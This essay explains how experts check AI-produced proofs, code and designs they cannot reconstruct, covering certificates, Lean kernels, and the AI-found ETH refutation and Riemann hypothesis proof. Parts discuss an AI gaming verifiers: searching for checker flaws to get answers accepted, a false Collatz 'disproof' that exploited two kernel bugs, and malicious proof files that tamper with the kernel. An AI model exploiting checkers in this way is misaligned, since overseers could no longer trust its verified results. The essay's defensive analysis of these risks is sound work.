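# Checking AI outputs that experts cannot reconstruct: mathematics, chip design, code and medicine

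## What it means to check a result one could not have produced

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, circuit designs, computer programs and medical recommendations that the experts who receive them could not have produced and often cannot explain. Mathematicians still build on the theorems, companies still ship the code, and a doctor with a patient waiting must accept or overrule the recommendation. They all have to judge whether an output is right without having been able to produce it. Sometimes this is easy, and sometimes nobody knows a good way to do it. How hard an output is to check depends surprisingly little on how hard it was to produce.

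People often use "checking" to cover four different abilities. An expert can *produce* an output if she can arrive at it unaided. She can *reconstruct* it if she can reproduce or explain the reasoning that led to it. She *understands* it if she knows why it works well enough to predict what would happen if the problem changed a little. She can *check* it if she can establish, by any route, that it meets a stated requirement. She may have any one of these abilities without the others.

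### From 8051 to RSA-896

A slow way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 is to try dividing it by each prime in order. The first twenty-two primes fail, and then 83 divides it exactly, giving 97. Someone who is given the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication.

8051 can also be factored quickly by noticing that it equals 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factors, here into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A person who follows these steps has reconstructed a derivation, and one who sees that the method is quick only because the two factors are close together has understood it. Multiplying the factors to check the answer gives the same result for both people, and for someone who guessed.

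RSA numbers pose the same puzzle, but they are so large that the search takes a great deal of computing. Each is the product of two secret primes. The company RSA published a list of them in 1991 as a challenge, because anyone who can factor such numbers can break the encryption scheme of the same name. In 2020 a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250. The search took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which is 896 bits or 270 digits long, using the company's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running around the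 clock.

The page on which Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the result contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors, which is all a reader needs to check it. Any laptop can multiply the factors in an instant and show for certain whether their product is RSA-896. Partial checks can be done by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, whose last three digits match those of RSA-896. The factors begin 6366 and 6472; 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, and RSA-896 begins 4120. A right answer must pass these consistency checks, but a wrong one may pass them too. For example, a made-up second factor with random final digits would pass the first check one time in a thousand.

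Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, had posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Lu gave no method beyond a remark about paper and pencil. GPUs and AI agents had helped, as kjfriedo reported for the Czech site Root.cz in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, supposed that Lu had picked primes at random and tried them one by one, which cannot be right, since there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of that length. One division confirmed the result, and would have done so however Lu had found the number.

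### Specifications, certificates and checkers

Multiplication settles the matter because the requirement is exact. A stated requirement against which someone checks an output is a *specification*, and Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, give it a general form. A precondition φ(x) states what counts as a legitimate input x. A postcondition ψ(x, y) states what makes y a correct output for that input. Some algorithms return, along with y, a piece of extra information w, the *certificate* or witness, and a small separate program, the checker, tests whether x, y and w fit together. Write W(x, y, w) for the condition it tests. The scheme works if someone has proved, once and for all, that

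$$\varphi(x) \wedge W(x,y,w) \rightarrow \psi(x,y).$$

In words: if the input is legitimate and the test passes, the answer is right.

In factoring, the answer serves as its own certificate. The example that Alkassar and colleagues use, the greatest common divisor, is more instructive. Suppose a program returns 97 as the largest number that divides both 8051 and 8633. That 97 divides both is easy to confirm (the quotients are 83 and 89). But the answer also contains a universal claim, a claim about every case: *no* larger number divides both. The certificate for this is the pair −15 and 14, because

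14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 120,862 − 120,765 = 97.

Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must also divide −15 × 8051 + 14 × 8633, which equals 97, so no common divisor can be larger than 97. A reader can check this without knowing how −15 and 14 were found.

A good checker is *sound*, meaning it accepts nothing wrong, and *complete*, meaning it rejects nothing right. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. When answers come with certificates, completeness requires only that the checker accept every valid certificate. It can still reject a correct answer that has a bad certificate. For example, it rejects 97 with the pair −15 and 13, although 97 is right. Acceptance by a sound checker therefore shows that an answer is right, but rejection does not show that it is wrong.

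Acceptance settles the matter only if the checker itself is right. The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be right for the check to mean what it seems to mean. The user relies on the compiler, the machine and the specification as well as the checker, so Alkassar and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the checker "all the user has to trust". Their own work also turned up a faulty checker in LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms. LEDA's makers had adopted certificates around 1995, after an early release misclassified some graphs. One of its programs finds a largest possible matching in a network, where a matching is a set of links no two of which share an endpoint. The program takes many pages to explain, but its checker fits on one, short enough that the developers considered its correctness evident. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn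 and Nipkow, 2019) recounts that an attempt to verify the checker formally revealed a failure of soundness, because it never tested whether the links in the answer belonged to the network. Given three towns with roads from A to B and from B to C, the checker would have accepted a non-existent road from A to C.

The specification can also be the weak part of a check. *Automation and Validation*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes aircraft collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee of correctness held for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The post argues that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than a proof assistant is to accept a false proof. That seems right, and it matters to anyone who treats a correctness check as evidence of safety. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026),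 the factoring computation ran on idle GPUs. Multiplying the two factors confirms the result, but it gives no evidence about whether the software did anything else on those machines.

### "Yes" answers, "no" answers and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theory studies how much computation problems require. It calls a procedure efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient procedure can solve. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an efficient procedure can check, and co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates.

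The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. An assignment that does so can be checked in one pass through the list. If none exists, there may be no comparably short proof of that. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows a form of certificate that is always short when all of them fail. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, another post on Cook's blog, puts the difficulty as "How do you know whether you’ve looked hard enough?" Similarly, a single failing input disproves the claim that no input makes a program fail, but a thousand successful runs don't prove it.

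Still, some "no" answers have short proofs. For example, 8051 has no divisor between 2 and 50, and the factorisation 83 × 97 proves it because both factors are prime. When the factors are large, their primality needs its own evidence, and mathematicians have certificates for that.

Whether P equals NP, so that every problem with easily checked answers would also be easy to solve, remains open. But one widely used assumption about how hard the searching must be fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on n variables. In other words, each extra variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor, whatever the method. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's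 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm brings the exponential part of the running time down to

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

whose exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. So some searches are faster than theorists had assumed, while checking a proposed assignment is exactly as easy as it was.

The algorithm changes nothing in practice for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. It also gives nothing new for other famous NP problems such as the Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

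The refutation is also a good example of a result that people could check before they understood it. According to the provenance note to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, in 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) and with no human input. The result also has a *formal proof*, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The language is Lean, and a small program called its *proof checker*, or kernel, accepts or rejects the steps. The paper's page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Reconstruction was quick in this case, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs for human readers. Fortnow, who had not verified the proof personally, already thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

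That order of events is becoming common. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that on a Sunday afternoon in July an AI model resolved a problem open since 1939, and that others had verified the result by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. One caption in the article is the question of how much a solution is worth if one can't understand how the AI reached it. This is a fair question about the result's value, but the overnight check had already settled whether the result was true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI in November, raises the same question on a larger scale.

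### Trust without reconstruction

An expert who cannot reconstruct an output has, broadly, three routes to trusting it:

- a certificate, which lets a simple procedure confirm the answer;
- a test or measurement of this particular output, such as running the program or simulating the circuit;
- the track record of the system that produced it, meaning how often its earlier outputs of the same kind turned out right.

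These are not equally strong. A valid certificate covers the whole specification, including any universal claims. A test covers the cases tested and whatever one can responsibly infer from them. A track record describes the system's outputs in general, so it is weakest when the present case is unusual. If a system is right nine times in ten, a user can expect one error in ten but can't tell from the record which answer is wrong. A good record can also make the checks around a system look more reliable than they are. LEDA's users had gone several years without discovering an error in its graph algorithms, even though the flaw in the matching checker was there the whole time. Presumably the matching program never returned a link that didn't exist, so the flaw never let a wrong answer through. An AI system whose training rewards it for getting answers accepted might well find such a flaw.

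Much of AI safety research is about supervision under these conditions. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot do or directly judge. A supervisor might have one AI system criticise another's work, or break a long task into pieces small enough for a person to assess. The *generation-verification gap*, which a later section defines mathematically, is the difference between how well an agent can check answers and how well it can produce them. For example, a person with a calculator has a very large gap on RSA-896, because they have no realistic chance of finding the factors but can reliably confirm them.

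Scalable oversight depends on checking being easier than producing, because every method eventually relies on a judgement that a person, or a weaker and more trusted system, can make. Criticism from a second AI helps only if the supervisor can tell a sound objection from a spurious one. Splitting up a task likewise helps only if the supervisor can judge the pieces and whether they add up to the whole. A weak supervisor can hold a much stronger system to a standard when checking is much easier than producing, but when it is no easier, supervision fails at about the point where the task exceeds the supervisor's own ability.

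## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computer before anyone understood it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far of an output that experts could check but could not reconstruct. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published no paper, only a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files in the formal language Lean. The archive contains 17,374,215 lines, almost none of them comments, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of it. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). The day after the release, the developers and volunteers who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as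 correct.

Referees could not have checked the proof by reading it. The note put a prose version at more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. A referee reading fifty pages a day would still need more than three years to finish.

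### The hypothesis in one line of Lean

The Riemann zeta function ζ turns one complex number, s, into another. Where the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and a standard construction extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how irregularly the primes fall among the whole numbers, and the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that rely on it, as Maier notes.

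Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the hypothesis, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It consists of these parts:

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | at which ζ is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | if s is not one of −2, −4, −6, … |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
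| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

The statement excludes s = 1 because ζ has no value there, whereas every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Alpöge's archive contains proofs of this statement and of four others that extend it to the Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of ζ describe the primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7.

### How Lean checks a proof

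Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 97, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So if h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A, then h(a) is a proof of B. To check that step, the kernel only has to confirm that h takes proofs of A and that a is one. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of a huge number of such expressions nested inside one another, and the kernel checks them with a fixed set of rules about as simple as this one.

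Mathematicians and AI models write shorter scripts, and Lean's front end generates these expressions from them. A mistake in the front end doesn't affect soundness, because the kernel should reject a wrong expression wherever it came from. For the same reason, nobody needs to trust Claude or know how it found the argument.

Much can still go wrong outside the kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena, with four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*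 (2026), answers them in order.

### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks right. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number that is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all a, b and c in ℕ, the natural numbers. But ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

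People would at least notice that slip, since nobody could prove the result. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the definition in the table also had the condition that the real part of s exceeds 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it.

This question has an unusually good answer for the Riemann hypothesis. The definition was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody tailored it to the proof, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. It is also short enough for a mathematician to read in a minute, although it relies on Mathlib's definition of ζ, which volunteers also read. Many theorems are much harder to state. A current attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according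 to Xena. OpenAI's October papers, the subject of the next section, include formal statements that do not state the claimed theorem at all.

Maier mentions another piece of evidence that deserves more attention. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal derivation and obtained Robin's inequality, which holds that

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n \quad \text{for every } n > 5040,$$

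where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is a constant, about 0.577. Mathematicians have long known that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality contains no zeta function and no complex numbers, so if Mathlib's definition of ζ were subtly wrong, the derivation would very probably have failed.

### Does the code compile?

To compile the archive, Lean runs every file, turns the scripts into full expressions and passes these to the kernel. With millions of lines, this takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines earlier in 2026, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the Riemann archive takes 21 hours to compile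 on a powerful cloud server.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 Lean files in the archive without errors on the day of its release. He also found 8,322 Mathlib files identical byte for byte to the official copies, which matters because a doctored library could have changed the meaning of ζ. Dozens of other people have since compiled the archive with the same result.

Compiling a proof can also be unsafe, even if the proof is correct. Lean files are programs, and in principle they can delete files on the computer that compiles them. Buzzard therefore ran the Fermat code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine.

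### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` might prove something else. An author could redefine a symbol somewhere in 175,000 files so that the final line looks like Mathlib's statement but means something weaker.

A tool called Comparator deals with this by testing whether the submitted theorem is exactly the one stated in a "challenge" file. The user writes this file, which imports only Mathlib and has `sorry`, Lean's marker for a gap, where the proof should go. According to Lean's documentation, the user also lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator and a comparison mode in a newer checker called con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

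Checking the list of axioms guards against an obvious way to cheat, since anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sutherland found that all five theorems depend on only three axioms, which come with Lean and which almost all of Mathlib's users accept. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

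### Is the proof valid?

If the theorem is stated correctly, the result depends on whether the kernel was right to accept the proof. Code that runs during compilation could in principle tamper with the kernel's memory, or write compiled files directly and skip the kernel. The main checks therefore used an export, a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists every definition, theorem and proof expression as plain data. A checker reads this file without executing any of it, so malicious code in the original sources cannot run during the check.

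Such code might still have influenced what went into the export, but if the file contains a valid proof of the right statement, the theorem is true however the file was produced. The export is a certificate, like the pair −15 and 14 that confirmed a greatest common divisor in the previous section, but far longer.

By the evening of 20 November, UTC, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | Who wrote it | Result |
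|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, module by module | Lean's developers | accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Claude, under Joachim Breitner, in Lean | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | accepted all 175,187 modules |

A declaration is a single definition or theorem, and the total includes many that Lean generates automatically. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support one kind of data type in it. This limitation of the checker is not evidence against the proof.

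The certificate was published before all the checking runs had finished. It lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but by Maier's account, that kernel's runs on the full export had not produced a result by the morning of 22 November. Only the module-by-module replay had finished. The gap soon stopped mattering, because Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems on 25 November, in about 76,000 lines, and it passed a separate check. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran it through Comparator's strictest mode and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

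### The false disproof of Collatz

Acceptance by several checkers is convincing only if they don't share a weakness, and an incident four months earlier had shown that this danger was real. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows.

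Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new types in terms of old ones, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. To process a nested definition like this, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter of the definition appeared in none of its data fields, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked it. A malformed expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but a program can send definitions straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

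Lean users are supposed to protect themselves against such bugs by running a second checker. The Collatz file had passed one called nanoda, which shares no code with the official kernel and does check the spot that the kernel skipped. But the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. In expressions that extract one component from a compound object, it failed to verify the name of the object's type. The file put such an expression in the spot that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

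De Moura reasonably concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But the usual argument for a second checker is that two programs are unlikely to fail at the same point by accident, and that argument is much weaker against a capable system that searches for a point where both fail. Adding checkers helps only if they have separate origins. lean4lean, for instance, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had modelled that part on the kernel's code.

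An AI system specialised in cybersecurity, run by Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, found further mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean mark a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's archive uses. If the only evidence had been that the archive compiled without errors, a sceptic would have had good reason to doubt the proof. Checks of the export by other programs and newer versions of Lean address that worry.

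AI systems have shown little sign so far of exploiting such bugs unprompted. Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless asked.

### Checkers that come with their own proofs

Breitner thought the real remedy was a *verified* checker, one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. On 30 July he began a first attempt with Claude, a checker that would justify each step separately in set theory. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He abandoned it, but con-leche came out of this work.

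Any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts is guaranteed to have a model in set theory, meaning that all of them can be interpreted as facts about sets. No such interpretation could make `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This guarantee rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind and also addresses doubts about whether Lean's logic is sound. It doesn't make checking slower, since con-leche needs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

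The guarantee covers con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version of it, and the compiler could have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler could make con-leche accept something false, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

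The checking looks badly circular. Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude also wrote both con-leche and the proof that con-leche is consistent. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

It is less so on inspection, because Lean's official kernel, which Claude did not create, checked the proof of con-leche's consistency. Bugs in that kernel made con-leche necessary in the first place, and a similar bug could have let a faulty consistency proof through. con-leche would then lose its guarantee and become an ordinary checker, but a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still have to get past nanoda. Bailey wrote nanoda in a different language, using deliberately different methods, and it accepted the full export.

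Claude Code's role was to run commands and report the results. Sutherland published the export, the commands and the digital fingerprints of every file, and the quickest check takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. So many people were repeating the runs that a false report would soon have been discovered.

The consistency proof still assumes that the set theory behind its model is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most mathematicians already make it.

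### Is it a proof?

Few people now doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but people dispute whether Alpöge and Claude have proved it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that their result isn't a proof in the sense that mathematicians should care about. In the philosophers' view, a proof gives a reader grounds for belief that don't depend on anyone's word, because she can in principle go through it herself. That requires an argument that people can grasp and pass on to one another. De Toffoli and Duede grant that formal proofs are widely seen as the ideal, but hold that the flood of AI-generated ones should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

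Their essay also provides grounds for a reply. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the standard explanation of why they still establish theorems is that someone could, in principle, write them out formally. If the possibility of a formal proof is enough to support a theorem, an actual formal proof should support it at least as well. So their argument is strong on what proofs are good for, but much weaker on whether this theorem has been established.

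The point about taking someone's word is harder to dismiss, and it came up earlier with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them. Nobody could go through the calculation by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made mathematics partly an empirical science. Belief in the theorem now depended on carefully written programs reliably giving true answers, which is an assumption about equipment, like the assumption that a thermometer is accurate.

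Tyler Burge offered a different view in 1998. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She isn't running an experiment on her brain, and she can go on without first studying how reliable her memory is. Burge thought that a computer can play the same role as memory. Appel and Haken understood exactly what their program did with each case, so it carried out their own reasoning faster than they could.

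A language model doesn't fit that description, since nobody can say what reasoning it carries out at a given moment. If Claude had only stated that the Riemann hypothesis is true, Claude's track record would have been the only reason to believe the claim. But some philosophers have pointed out that Burge's argument applies to the checker. If a model stores a full formal proof and a program that people understand checks each step, then people can know the theorem through the checker, even though the model is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read.

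This seems the best description of what happened in November, though it fits con-leche less well than it fits nanoda and the official kernel, because people understand con-leche only as far as they have studied Claude's code. Tymoczko was also partly right, since people treated Lean as they would an instrument. During 2026 their confidence in it fell when someone reported a bug and recovered when someone fixed it. Burge's defenders can reply that memory is fallible too, and that grounds for belief may be good even if they are open to correction.

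Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, a project of about 20 work-years, takes a more practical view. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science. By that standard, the Lean proof is better than most published proofs.

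Landymore reports that Alpöge's release also forced Ravi Vakil of Stanford to post, the same day and a year ahead of schedule, a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The proof had everything De Toffoli and Duede ask for in form, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, readers who used AI models had told Vakil of problems in the draft.

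### The part that nobody can yet explain

Mathematicians can use the theorem right away without understanding Alpöge's archive. Every result that assumed the Riemann hypothesis can now drop the assumption. The archive covers ζ and the Dirichlet L-functions, but number theorists also care about many other L-functions, for which the analogous hypothesis is a separate question. Someone who understood the proof could judge whether its method might work for those too, but a kernel's confirmation that the proof is correct doesn't help with that.

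The broad outline is already clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three stages:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. The bound is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds throughout long ranges of x that begin as far out as one likes.
2. An integral transform converts these sums into a function of a complex variable, in which any zero of ζ would show up as a point where the function becomes infinite. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict the bound, so there are none.
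3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each non-trivial zero to the left of the line with one to the right. Since there are none to the right, all of them lie on the line.

The later stages use meththat number theorists know well, and two kernels have separately checked that a bound of this kind implies the hypothesis. The difficult part is the arithmetic, where the proof builds chains of about √x "theta lifts" (operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another) and draws on several other deep theories.

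Shortening the code has helped, but less than the reduction in length might imply, because a short formal proof can be just as hard to understand as a long one. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original archive. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's rewrite is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a longer edition of about 300,000 lines includes documentation for human readers. Other mathematicians may eventually reuse much of this material.

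Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI models, and its second draft is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the central bound, then reduces that bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December Olga Holtz posted a shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It derives the hypothesis from an average of a sum over primes and puts the remaining arithmetic estimate in a cleaner form. According to its abstract, the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound.

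## OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics papers: does the checked statement match the claim?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased AI model. Many of their theorems had no vetted formal statement, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which already had a one-line statement when its proof appeared six weeks later. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the theorem in the paper. By mid-November, nobody had done this for many of the 722 papers.

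*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and that the papers concern 372 of them. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

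Published figures for how much of this work has Lean code look inconsistent, mostly because the sources count different things. There are more papers than problems because one result can take several papers. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, groups 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, presumably a smaller number because related papers can share a theorem. Leech and colleagues give 42%, but for *complete* Lean certificates, which would be about 300 if the figure refers to papers and about 156 if it refers to problems. The totals also depend on the date, because OpenAI planned to add formalisations as it obtained them.

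OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A referee might miss such an error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on it. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

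### Lean code for a different theorem

A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main claim. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, contains no statement of the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture. The conjecture, from 1960, is roughly that a number measuring how singular a ring is cannot fall when one passes to a larger ring in a well-behaved way. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture.

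OpenAI never claimed it was. Buzzard suspects the company released the papers while some formalisations were still unfinished. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can easily draw the wrong conclusion. For instance, the "Lean" badge in Fortnow's catalogue means that the repository contains some formalisation for a family of papers, but it doesn't identify which theorems were formalised.

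*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews an earlier batch of ten results from August. It distinguishes the theorem in the paper, the achievement advertised in the announcement, and the proposition in Lean, which is the only one of the three that the kernel checks.

### Statements that look right

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, mentioned in the previous section, reads:

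`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement is false when a, b and c are all 0, but it still compiles because Lean checks proofs, not whether a statement given without a proof is true. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

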